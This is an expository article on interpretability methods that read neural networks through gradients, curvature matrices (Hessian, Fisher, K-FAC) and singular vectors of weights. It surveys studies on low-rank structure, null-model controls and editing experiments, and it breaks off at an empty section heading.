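# What gradient and weight-space directions reveal about a neural network's computation and values

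## What can be decomposed, and what counts as insight

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm measures how badly the network does on some examples, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the result, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps. After enough repetitions, the network can translate, write code or recognise images. Nobody chose its individual weights, and reading them one at a time explains almost nothing. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network computes.

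Much interpretability work studies activations, the numbers that flow through a network while it processes an input. A smaller body of work studies the weights, along with the gradients, weight changes and curvature that arise during training. These are enormous vectors and matrices, and their variation often concentrates in a few directions. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of such concentration in weights, gradients and activations, even where nothing in the training setup requires it. Those few directions could be read as the network's main ideas. They might correspond to something the network computes, or offer a way to change its behaviour. A more ambitious reading is that they might reveal something about its values, meaning preferences that stay consistent across situations.

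### Loss, gradient and weight space

Training starts from a loss, a single number that is high when the network predicts badly. Write θ for the list of all the weights and ℓₙ(θ) for the loss on training example n. The total loss is the average over N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ)

For a language model, ℓₙ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word).

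Weight space is the space in which every possible setting of θ is one point. A network with a million weights has a million-dimensional weight space, and a direction in it is a joint change of many weights in fixed proportions. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights:

∇L(θ) = (∂L/∂θ₁, ∂L/∂θ₂, …)

The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. A per-example gradient, ∇ℓₙ(θ), is the gradient of the loss on a single example or token, and ∇L is the average of these gradients.

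Within one layer, two vectors determine the gradient from a single example. Suppose the layer multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W to give s = Wh, and let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to s. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to W form the matrix ghᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢhⱼ.

The gradient of the training loss mostly reflects what a network still gets wrong, so a skill it has mastered may leave hardly any trace in the gradient. The usual loss for classifiers and language models is softmax cross-entropy. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the derivative of this loss at the network's output is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. When the network is confidently right, that difference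 is close to zero, and the rest of the gradient usually shrinks with it.

### Singular values, curvature and K-FAC

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix M as a sum of rank-one matrices:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and the same goes for v₁, v₂, …. The singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Their squares add up to the sum of M's squared entries, so σ₁² divided by that sum is the share of it that the first term accounts for. Keeping the first r terms gives the closest matrix to M of rank r, a result that Balzano and colleagues trace to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. A matrix has low rank when a few terms reproduce it exactly or nearly. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same decomposition applied after subtracting the average row from every row.

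The gradient gives the slope of the loss. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, requires second derivatives, and the Hessian is the matrix that holds them:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

A step of length ε along a unit vector d changes the loss L by about ε dᵀ∇L + ½ε² dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. If d is an eigenvector of H, then dᵀHd is its eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the loss curves along d. Researchers call the span of the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues (usually as many as there are classes to predict) the dominant subspace, and everything orthogonal to it the bulk subspace.

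The Fisher information matrix measures something slightly different, namely how far the network's predictions move when the weights do:

F = E[∇log p(y|x,θ) ∇log p(y|x,θ)ᵀ]

The average is over inputs x from the data and labels y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. For a small weight change Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, F equals, up to scaling, what the Hessian would be if the network's outputs depended linearly on its weights. So F never has negative eigenvalues, while a Hessian can. Researchers call both "curvature".

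The empirical Fisher uses the real labels instead of labels sampled from the model. It takes less compute than the Fisher, but Dangel and colleagues stress that it is a different matrix. If N per-example gradients are the rows of a matrix M, the empirical Fisher is MᵀM/N. An SVD of M therefore finds the eigenvectors of the empirical Fisher, even when it isn't meant as an analysis of curvature.

All these matrices are far too big to write down. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Fisher has a million million entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, found a way round this, known as K-FAC, which they designed to speed up training. Since each per-example gradient is ghᵀ, the layer's exact block is the average of ggᵀ ⊗ hhᵀ. Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces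 each entry of the left matrix by that entry times the whole right matrix. K-FAC takes the two averages separately:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[hhᵀ]

Two matrices of a million entries each are now enough. (Martens and Grosse write the factors in the opposite order because they unroll W by columns instead of rows.) The eigenvectors are also easy to find. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then uvᵀ is a direction in the layer's weights with curvature λμ. This direction pairs an input pattern, v, with an output direction, u. Its curvature is high when v is strong across the data and the loss is sensitive to changes along u.

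K-FAC makes this saving by discarding information about which input went with which error. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) describes the central step as treating a layer's inputs and its backpropagated errors as approximately independent. Suppose they are dependent, with half the examples having input h₁ and error g₁, and the other half having h₂ and g₂. All four vectors have length one, the two inputs are orthogonal, and so are the two errors. The exact Fisher has two directions with non-zero curvature, g₁h₁ᵀ and g₂h₂ᵀ, at ½ each. K-FAC gives four directions at ¼ each, including g₁h₂ᵀ and g₂h₁ᵀ, which correspond to no example.

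Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They say it is fairly accurate in practice, and show that it captured the coarse structure of the exact Fisher in a small digit classifier. Dangel and colleagues give two cases, neither much like a language model, in which K-FAC reproduces the Fisher exactly: a data set with a single point, and a network with no nonlinearities and a squared-error loss. The common form of K-FAC also drops the blocks that link one layer to another, so a mechanism that spans two layers would appear, at best, as two unrelated pieces.

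### Six objects

Researchers have applied these tools to six kinds of object. In the table, D is the number of weights in the network.

| Object | Matrix | What the leading direction is |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's gradient | Derivatives of the loss for one weight matrix | The rank-one change to the layer that alters the loss fastest |
| The Hessian, or an approximation to it | D × D second derivatives | The joint weight change along which the loss bends most |
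| A training run | One row per update or saved set of weights | The direction in which the weights varied most |
| Per-example gradients | One row per example or token | The weight change to which the examples' losses, taken together, respond most |
| Trained weights | One layer's weight matrix | The input pattern that the layer amplifies most, with the output it produces |
| A fine-tuning change | Weights after further training minus weights before | The input pattern whose treatment changed most, with the resulting change in output |

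Trained weights and fine-tuning changes are properties of finished networks, and anyone who has the files can run an SVD on them. Gradients and curvature also depend on the loss and examples the researcher picks, so different choices give different directions. A training run records how the weights changed, and they may have moved far early on in a direction that matters little to the final network. Some claims involve two of these objects. For example, the claim that gradient descent happens in a tiny subspace compares gradients with the top eigenvectors of the Hessian.

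Low rank also has more than one cause. In LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, the engineer restricts the change to each weight matrix to a chosen low rank from the start, so finding low rank afterwards only recovers that setting. Balzano and colleagues show that weight changes also concentrate when nobody imposes this restriction. In four kinds of image classifier, training noticeably changed only a small portion of the singular values of the next-to-last layer. One of the four was a deep linear network, which can only multiply its input by a matrix, however many layers it has, so concentration can evidently occur even when the computation is very simple. Balzano and colleagues add that the mathematical theory of why concentration arises covers almost only deep linear networks.

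### Two small examples

Suppose a network has two weights, and its gradients on three training examples are (3,0), (3,0) and (0,1). If these gradients are the rows of a matrix M, then MᵀM has 18 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first singular direction is therefore (1,0), and it carries 18/19 of the total squared size, or about 95 percent. A researcher could truthfully report that one direction explains 95 percent of the gradients, but this shows only that the gradient along the first weight is large and repeated. The result would be the same whether the first two examples shared a grammatical rule or were duplicates of one sentence in the training data.

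The 95 percent also depends on how the weights are scaled and whether the gradients are centered. If we write the second weight as ten times a new parameter, the network's function stays the same, but the third gradient becomes (0,10) by the chain rule. The squared sizes are then 18 and 100, so the top direction changes to (0,1), with 85 percent. If we instead keep the original weights and subtract the average gradient first, as PCA does, all three gradients lie along (3,−1). That direction holds 100 percent of the variation but matches none of the original gradients.

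Now suppose that two examples really do carry two concepts, and that their gradients are unit vectors a and b, 45 degrees apart. Such an overlap is plausible because related concepts may well involve some of the same weights. The singular vectors of the stack lie along a+b and a−b, with squared singular values 1 + cos 45° ≈ 1.71 and 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29. The first is a blend, 22.5 degrees away from each concept, and the second is a contrast between them. Neither singular vector matches either concept, and no pair of singular vectors could match both, because singular vectors are perpendicular and a and b are not.

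The singular vectors also depend on how often each concept occurs. If a occurs in four examples and b in only one, the first singular vector is within 7 degrees of a, and a researcher might well recognise it. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 52 degrees from b. Singular vectors can fail to identify even perpendicular concepts. If the concepts are equally strong, their singular values are equal, and the decomposition determines only the subspace that the vectors span, as Balzano and colleagues point out. The plane containing a and b is still recovered in every one of these cases, which is some reason to trust claims about subspaces more than claims about individual singular vectors.

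### Four tests

Someone who claims that a direction gives insight into a network should be able to show four things:

1. The structure exceeds what a null model would produce.
2. It matches a behaviour that one can name.
3. Changing it changes that behaviour and little else.
4. It reveals something that was unknown, or that cheaper methods miss.

A null model is a random or structureless process that shows how much concentration would appear if nothing meaningful were there. That amount is often large. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that for a long random walk in very many dimensions, the first principal component captures about 60 percent of the variance and the first two together capture about 80 percent. Finding the same percentages in a training run therefore doesn't distinguish it from noise.

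*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant "responses" because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper gives a similar example using a language model with random weights. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal representations of 300 film-review sentences still distinguishes positive from negative better than chance. Results from a trained network should therefore be compared with those from a randomised network, rather than with chance. Researchers can address other questions by resetting one block of the network, rotating a representation at random, or using a partially trained copy as the control.

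The same paper calls correcting for such artefacts "a low bar", because a direction can pass that test without giving any insight. If a large network had a thousand gradients, half along a and half along b, they would easily beat any random baseline, but their singular vectors would still match neither concept. A sentence copied many times into the training data would also beat the baseline without revealing anything useful. Small gradients can still matter. The gradient (0,1) has only 5 percent of the total, but it could be the only one of the three that bears on the behaviour a researcher cares about.

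Matching a direction to a behaviour means stating what the direction does and then checking this on examples that weren't used to form the guess, because people can find a theme in almost any ten sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a subtler mistake, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. For example, a researcher shows that a concept can be read from an internal representation and reports this as evidence that the network computes it. The gap is wider for claims about values. A direction that lines up with refusing dangerous requests corresponds to a behaviour. To call it a value, one would have to show that it governs choices in situations quite unlike the examples that led to it.

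Intervention closes part of this gap. In an ablation, researchers remove a component and see which behaviour changes. In weight steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the weights and see whether the behaviour shifts. The condition "and little else" matters because a large enough change in almost any direction will lower some test score. A fair experiment therefore also includes random changes of the same size and tasks that should stay unaffected. Ablation can also miss a mechanism that matters. Networks often contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing even if it was producing the behaviour. According to the salmon paper, this overdetermination allows many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

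A direction can pass all of those checks and still offer little over a simpler method. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to find low-curvature components in a language model with 7 billion weights, and removed them to stop the model reciting memorised text. Exact recitation of a set of training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. A plain SVD of the weights, which requires no gradients, reduced it to 3.0 percent and harmed general text prediction about as much. On memorised historical quotations, recitation was 16.1 percent with K-FAC, 17.5 percent with the SVD, and 60 percent with a supervised method trained on other memorised passages. So in this model, K-FAC stopped recitation of unseen text far better than the supervised method did, but only slightly better than the SVD. Its advantage over the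 SVD was larger in an image classifier they trained with some deliberately wrong labels, where accuracy on the mislabelled training images was 66.5 percent after the K-FAC edit and 58.9 percent after the SVD edit.

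## What the singular vectors of one layer's gradient encode

Every training step produces a gradient for each weight matrix in the network. An SVD of one of these gradients takes little compute and gives a ranked list of pairs, each with a direction in the layer's input space and a direction in its output space. How the gradient is built up from individual tokens determines whether the top pair represents what the network is learning at that step.

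### A sum over tokens

A language model applies the same weight matrix W at every position in a text, so each position t has its own input hₜ and its own error signal gₜ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. Each position contributes the familiar product gₜhₜᵀ, and these add up:

∂L/∂W = g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + … + g_T h_Tᵀ

Each term has rank one, because all its columns are multiples of gₜ and all its rows are multiples of hₜ. The sum of T such terms has rank at most T or the smaller dimension of W, whichever is less. The rank can fall below both limits if the inputs or the error signals are linearly dependent.

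*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) checked this on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, using 100 short factual prompts and a loss on the final prediction only. It examined the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are pairs of weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. In every layer but the last, the rank of the gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5 percent of the time. In the last layer the rank was one. No attention layer follows that MLP block to carry information between positions, so only its output at the final token affects the loss. This exception disappears in ordinary training because the loss includes predictions at every position.

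A layer's weight gradient is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so for a six-token prompt, a gradient matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns has rank six at most, regardless of what the network has learned. A training batch usually has many more tokens than the matrix has rows, so the token count no longer limits the rank. If the gradient of a large batch is still close to low rank, the terms must be concentrated in a few shared directions for some other reason.

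The singular vectors of the sum are generally not the vectors of any token. If u is an output singular vector with singular value σ, the matching input vector is

v = (1/σ) Σₜ (gₜ·u) hₜ

This is a weighted sum of all the inputs, in which a token gets more weight if its error signal lies along u. The singular pairs match individual tokens' input and error vectors only if different tokens have orthogonal inputs and orthogonal errors, and the terms differ in size. Otherwise they usually blend tokens, as the singular vectors blended the two overlapping concepts in the earlier example.

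Adding up the terms can also destroy information. If the same input occurs twice, once with error g and once with error −g, the two terms cancel and contribute nothing to the layer's gradient, even if each token's own gradient is large. Nobody can recover the tokens from the sum without further information, because infinitely many sets of rank-one terms add up to the same matrix.

### Where low rank comes from

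Consider a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Hidden unit j computes σ(wⱼ·x), where σ now denotes the activation function, and the output is the sum of the hidden units weighted by aⱼ. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output. With squared error, rᵢ is the residual (the prediction minus the label), up to a constant factor. By the chain rule, the error signal at hidden unit j is proportional to rᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ).

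If σ were linear, its slope σ′ would be constant, and every example's error signal would be a multiple of the same vector a. The gradient would then be proportional to a(Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ)ᵀ, which has rank one however many examples there are. With a nonlinear σ, the slope varies from example to example, so the error signals can point in different directions and the gradient can have a higher rank.

How badly it breaks is the subject of Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*. They assume Gaussian inputs that vary a great deal along one direction q, the spike, and less in all the others, which they call the bulk. Each input then has a bulk part bᵢ and a spike part along q. The slope likewise splits into its average for each hidden unit and the variation around that average. Multiplying out gives four pieces:

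| | Bulk part of the input | Spike part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope | Rank one, with input direction Σᵢ rᵢbᵢ | Rank one, with input direction q |
| Variation in slope | A remainder with no dominant direction | Rank one, with input direction q |

The two pieces in the top row share an output direction, and the two on the right share an input direction. Without the remainder, the gradient therefore has rank at most two.

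Which piece dominates depends first on the size of the spike. Sonthalia and colleagues write the spread along q as n^ν, where n is the number of training examples and the strongest bulk direction has a spread of one. Under some further conditions, the gradient is close to rank one when ν is below ¼, and usually lines up with the residual-weighted sum Σᵢ rᵢbᵢ. Between ¼ and ½ it is close to rank two. From ½ upwards it can be close to rank one again, but it then lines up with q. In their simulations, which use 750 examples, the thresholds are spreads of about 5 and 27. Even a small spike can dominate the gradient if the residuals correlate with the inputs' positions along q.

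The strength of the residual-aligned piece also depends on the activation function. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a slope that jumps between 0 and 1. This large variation in slope makes the piece weaker than it is with smooth activation functions. In one simulation with ReLU, the piece did not stand out from the other singular values until Sonthalia and colleagues added a little random noise to the inputs. A penalty on the network's sensitivity to its weights had the opposite effect and favoured the spike.

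The scaling of the output also affects how much the leading input direction changes during training. Experiments compared two networks with the same initial weights and the same data. One divided its output by the number of hidden units (the mean-field scaling), which made the first predictions close to zero and the residuals close to the labels with the sign reversed. Its leading direction stayed stable through training. The other divided its output by the square root of that number (the neural-tangent-kernel scaling), so its first predictions were not negligible, and its leading direction moved considerably.

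In the spike case, it is hard to read the leading vector as a learned feature, because the direction q is essentially the first principal component of the inputs, which PCA finds without labels or a network. This case occurs in practice. Sonthalia and colleagues estimate ν at about 0.78 for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and the data-aligned part dominated its gradient. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that they first passed through a pretrained network, the estimate was 0.36 and the residual-aligned part was prominent. A sensible precaution is to compare any leading gradient vector with the top principal component of the layer's inputs before naming it.

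The residual-aligned direction is a better candidate for a learned feature because it depends on the task. But it is a sum of inputs weighted by current errors, so it reflects what the network still has to correct more than what it has learned. With a spike of intermediate size, q also replaced it as the leading direction partway through training, even though the training loss kept falling smoothly.

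### Few outputs, few directions

With K outputs instead of one, if the slopes were constant, every error signal at the hidden layer would be a combination of K vectors, one for each output. The gradient would then have rank at most K.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of linear networks to two-layer nonlinear networks. It proves a bound on how far each step of gradient descent can move the first layer's weights outside a fixed 2K-dimensional subspace. If the activation function is smooth and the initial weights are small, the function's slope at each input starts close to its slope at zero, so the first gradient is close to rank K. This fails for ReLU, because its slope depends on the sign of the input, however small the input is.

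The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the second layer stays fixed, the loss is squared error, and the data are whitened (rescaled to have equal variance in every direction). Whitened data have no spike, so the low rank in this theorem comes only from the small number of outputs. In experiments, the pattern also held with four-layer networks, unwhitened data and cross-entropy loss, but it was weaker with Adam and Muon, two optimisers that rescale the gradient before each step.

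Xu and colleagues also tested whether the particular subspace matters. They trained compressed networks confined to 2K dimensions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel clothing pictures in ten classes. A network confined to the predicted 20 dimensions almost exactly matched the full network's test accuracy throughout training, but one that started from 20 random dimensions got stuck at a clearly worse solution. In VGG-16, a larger image classifier, compressing the final layers gave close to the full network's accuracy when they trained the whole network, but 5 to 10 percent less when they trained only those layers. The version with random dimensions never did better than guessing.

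That is a fair null model, and the predicted subspace performs much better. One forward and one backward pass through the untrained network are enough to find this subspace. Half of its input directions come from the first gradient. With small initial weights, these are approximately the directions that correlate linearly with the labels, and for a classifier they span the summed images of each class. The other half come from the random initial weights. The whole subspace is therefore fixed before the network has learned anything, so finding that the updates occupy 20 dimensions doesn't identify 20 learned concepts. Any interesting computation has to lie in what training does inside the subspace.

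Language models fall outside the theorem, which requires K to be less than half the number of inputs. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than the width of any of its layers. The evidence for such models is mostly empirical. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the low-rank structure of language-model weights to gradient subspaces that stabilize during training. The amount of low-rank structure varies considerably between components of the same model. Jaiswal and colleagues use this variation to decide how far to compress each matrix and which ones to fine-tune, neither of which requires knowing what any direction means.

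### Reading the error signals as words

*Backward Lens* avoids the mixing problem by using the inputs hₜ and error signals gₜ, which are available separately for a single prompt, instead of singular vectors. Katz and colleagues translate each of these vectors into words with the logit lens, an existing technique that treats a vector from the middle of a language model as if it were the final one. It multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

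There is a good reason to expect words in the error signals. Once the derivative at the model's output (predicted probabilities minus a 1 at the target token) passes back through the output matrix, it becomes a weighted sum of token embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens:

Σₖ pₖeₖ − e_target

Here pₖ is the probability of token k and eₖ is its embedding. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step adds the target's embedding and subtracts the embeddings of tokens to which the model currently assigns high probability. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, this gradient also reaches earlier layers directly, where it is added to the gradients that pass through later layers.

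The update to an MLP block's first matrix adds or subtracts a multiple of the input hₜ from each hidden unit's weights, so the unit responds more or less strongly to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix moves the block's output for that input along −gₜ, towards the target. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift".

One example used the gradient that would make GPT-2 medium answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". In layer 14, the error signal at the last token translated to "Paris" and "Copenhagen" once its sign was reversed. The input at the same position translated to "Team". In Llama2-7B, the error signals for the same edit also contained "Barcelona", the answer the update was removing. Most tokens had error signals close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the large error signals were mostly at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token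 around the second quarter of the layers.

These readings are about as clear as interpretability results get, but "Paris" appears because the researchers put it in the loss. Its appearance confirms the algebra and doesn't reveal a belief or a plan in the model. Asking the model for its answer would be an easier way to get "Barcelona". The locations of the large error signals are more informative, since the loss alone doesn't determine them.

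Katz and colleagues then tested the account by editing GPT-2 XL without a backward pass. They built a rank-one matrix from the last token's input and the target's embedding, and added it to one layer. The table gives percentages over 1,000 factual edits, and its last column is accuracy on related prompts whose answers should stay the same. ROME is an established method for editing facts in language models.

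| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning the same layer | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| Rank-one shift | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |

The shift comes close to fine-tuning in every column, which is good evidence that it captures most of what a gradient update to this layer does. It also shares fine-tuning's weaknesses. More than half of the paraphrases still failed, and accuracy on related prompts fell by nearly half from an already low level. Katz and colleagues concede that such a test can fail to distinguish editing a fact from pushing the output towards a word.

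They also acknowledge other limits. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, and vectors close to zero translate into the same few meaningless tokens whatever their direction. They left out attention layers and considered only single edits with plain gradient descent. Fine-tuning usually involves many prompts over many steps, and the Adam optimiser changes both the rank and the weighting of each gradient matrix. A large batch would also bring back thousands of overlapping terms.

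### Derivatives with respect to inputs

Another line of work drops the loss and the weights from the derivative altogether. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, take the network's output f and differentiate it with respect to a layer's input h. They then average over the data:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

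This matrix, M, is the average gradient outer product. Its top eigenvector is the input direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. M uses gradients of the output rather than the loss, so it does not necessarily shrink as the network learns its task. This makes it useful for studying a trained model.

Their central conjecture is that, in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to M. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the input singular vectors of W, so if the conjecture holds, a layer learns to amplify exactly the input directions that matter most for the output. In four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer was at least 0.97. Across 121 tabular-data tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers.

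Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule, which gives ∇f(h) = Wᵀδ, where δ is the derivative of f with respect to the layer's output. M therefore has a factor of Wᵀ on the left and W on the right. If the average of δδᵀ were a multiple of the identity matrix, M would be proportional to WᵀW whatever the network had learned. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from W before forming WᵀW, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. They have proved the conjecture only for special cases in which layers train one at a time. Theory for the related learning algorithm, which they call a recursive feature machine, has gone furthest with linear models, as in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024).

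The method has nonetheless produced an unexpected result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it reached 90.8 percent accuracy. The diagonal of M, which gives the network's sensitivity to each pixel, was largest around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percent. When they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27.2 percent. So the network relied much more on the eyes than on the lips. This finding meets three of the four conditions for insight fairly well: it concerns a nameable behaviour, an intervention supports it, and it was new. However, the intervention changed the images, not the weights, and the result was easy to interpret because the inputs to a first layer are pixels. Deeper in the network, the eigenvectors are lists of activations that someone still has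 to interpret.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply the same matrix to large language models, but compute it from the gradients of a separate small classifier rather than the language model's. They collect labelled prompts, as few as 64 for a concept, and train the classifier on the language model's activations to tell which prompts contain the concept. They use the classifier's average gradient outer product to reweight the directions in the activations, then retrain the classifier, and repeat this several times. The matrix's top eigenvector for each layer is then the concept's direction. Adding this direction to the activations steered Llama-3.1-8B towards Shakespearean English or dishonesty, for example.

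A direction found this way reflects what separates two sets of prompts that the researchers chose, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody labeled. The gain in accuracy over simpler classifiers was also small. On HaluEval, a benchmark of invented facts, Beaglehole and colleagues detected the inventions with 93.8 percent accuracy by combining all the layers, compared with 93.5 percent for logistic regression combined in the same way. Using only the best single layer, logistic regression was more accurate, at 92.8 percent compared with 91.6.

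## What the sharpest directions of the loss encode

The singular vectors of a layer's gradient describe only that layer at one training step, while the Hessian of the loss covers all the layers together. In a classifier, the Hessian has only a few large eigenvalues, roughly one per class. After a short period of training, most of the gradient lies in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors.

### A few large eigenvalues

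*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) computed the exact Hessian of small networks with a few thousand weights. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, but a handful of outliers were much larger. Some eigenvalues were negative even after long training, but these were tiny in magnitude compared with the outliers.

To find out what determines the number of outliers, Sagun and colleagues varied the data and the network separately. They drew points from k Gaussian clusters, one per class, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units for k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes. When they kept the data fixed at 1,000 MNIST digits and widened the hidden layers from 10 units to 70, the largest eigenvalues barely changed. So the outliers depend much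 more on the data than on the size of the network.

The number of outliers matches the number of classes only loosely, because the count depends on the rule used to separate outliers from the rest of the spectrum. With 20 clusters, ReLU units and plain gradient descent, cutting the spectrum at its largest gap gave 4 outliers, while cutting at the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 21. With tanh units, the gap rule gave 2 or 3 outliers whether there were 2, 5, 10 or 20 clusters.

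Structureless data provide a null model. For logistic regression on a single Gaussian cluster, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a known distribution for random data, and there are no outliers. With two clusters, a large outlier appears. Sagun and colleagues cite a theorem for the simple case where one direction has ℓ times the variance of each of the others. That direction produces an outlier only when ℓ exceeds 1 + √α, where α is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With 100 dimensions per sample, ℓ has to exceed 11. The theorem assumes independent inputs, which real data don't provide, but it suggests that an outlier reflects strong shared structure.

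The pattern carries over to networks with tens of millions of weights. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) shows a bulk and about ten outliers in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on data sets with ten classes. Papyan had objected earlier, in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), that networks with thousands of weights might be a poor guide to networks this large.

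### Where the gradient points

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, compared the gradient with the dominant subspace, which they took to be the span of the top k eigenvectors for a task with k classes. Write g for the whole gradient ∇L, and g_top for its projection onto that subspace. The fraction of the gradient inside the subspace is

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

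They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on MNIST. They also trained a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, f_top started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. In the MNIST network, the top 20 eigenvectors held 20 percent of the squared gradient before training. After 50 steps, the top 10 held 93 percent and the next 10 held 1 percent. This network has about 90,000 weights, so a random direction would have about 0.01 percent of its squared length in any 10 dimensions.

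Finding eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so for a wider range of cases Gur-Ari and colleagues used a substitute:

overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. Multiplying g by H nearly erases its bulk part, so the angle is small only if that part was small to begin with. If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, f_top would be at least the square of the overlap.

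| Data | Model | Variation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No hidden layers | None | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | Smooth activation function | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | Lower learning rate | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | Larger batches | 0.97 |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | Random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Dropout, batch normalisation, extra layer | 0.93 |
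| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Adam optimiser | 0.89 |
| Noisy sine curve | Two hidden layers | Regression | 0.99 |

An overlap of 0.96 then implies that at least 92 percent of the gradient's squared length is in the dominant subspace, and 0.86 implies at least 74 percent. The random-label figures don't necessarily mean that the gradient is less concentrated there. Gur-Ari and colleagues estimate that a random vector lying entirely inside the subspace would have an overlap of about 0.87 if the top eigenvalues rise in equal steps.

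The dominant subspace also persists. To measure this, they projected the top eigenvectors from a later step onto the earlier subspace and averaged the squared lengths of the projections, which gives 1 if the subspace hasn't moved and 0 if it has become orthogonal. From about step 100, this average stayed substantial over long stretches of training, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. Persistence was roughly constant for up to nine top eigenvectors, one fewer than the number of classes, and fell steadily from ten onwards.

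These results don't show that any individual eigenvector is meaningful. The eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly inside a subspace that hardly moved. The gradient's direction within that subspace looked random to Gur-Ari and colleagues, so no single eigenvector represented what the network was learning. The top eigenvector of the MNIST network also involved weights in every layer. Gur-Ari and colleagues left open whether these eigenvectors have "any transparent meaning".

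The title of their paper claims more than their measurements show, since they measured where the gradient points. Gur-Ari and colleagues note that updating with g_top alone could change how training proceeds afterward. Song and colleagues later ran that experiment.

### Two clusters, two directions

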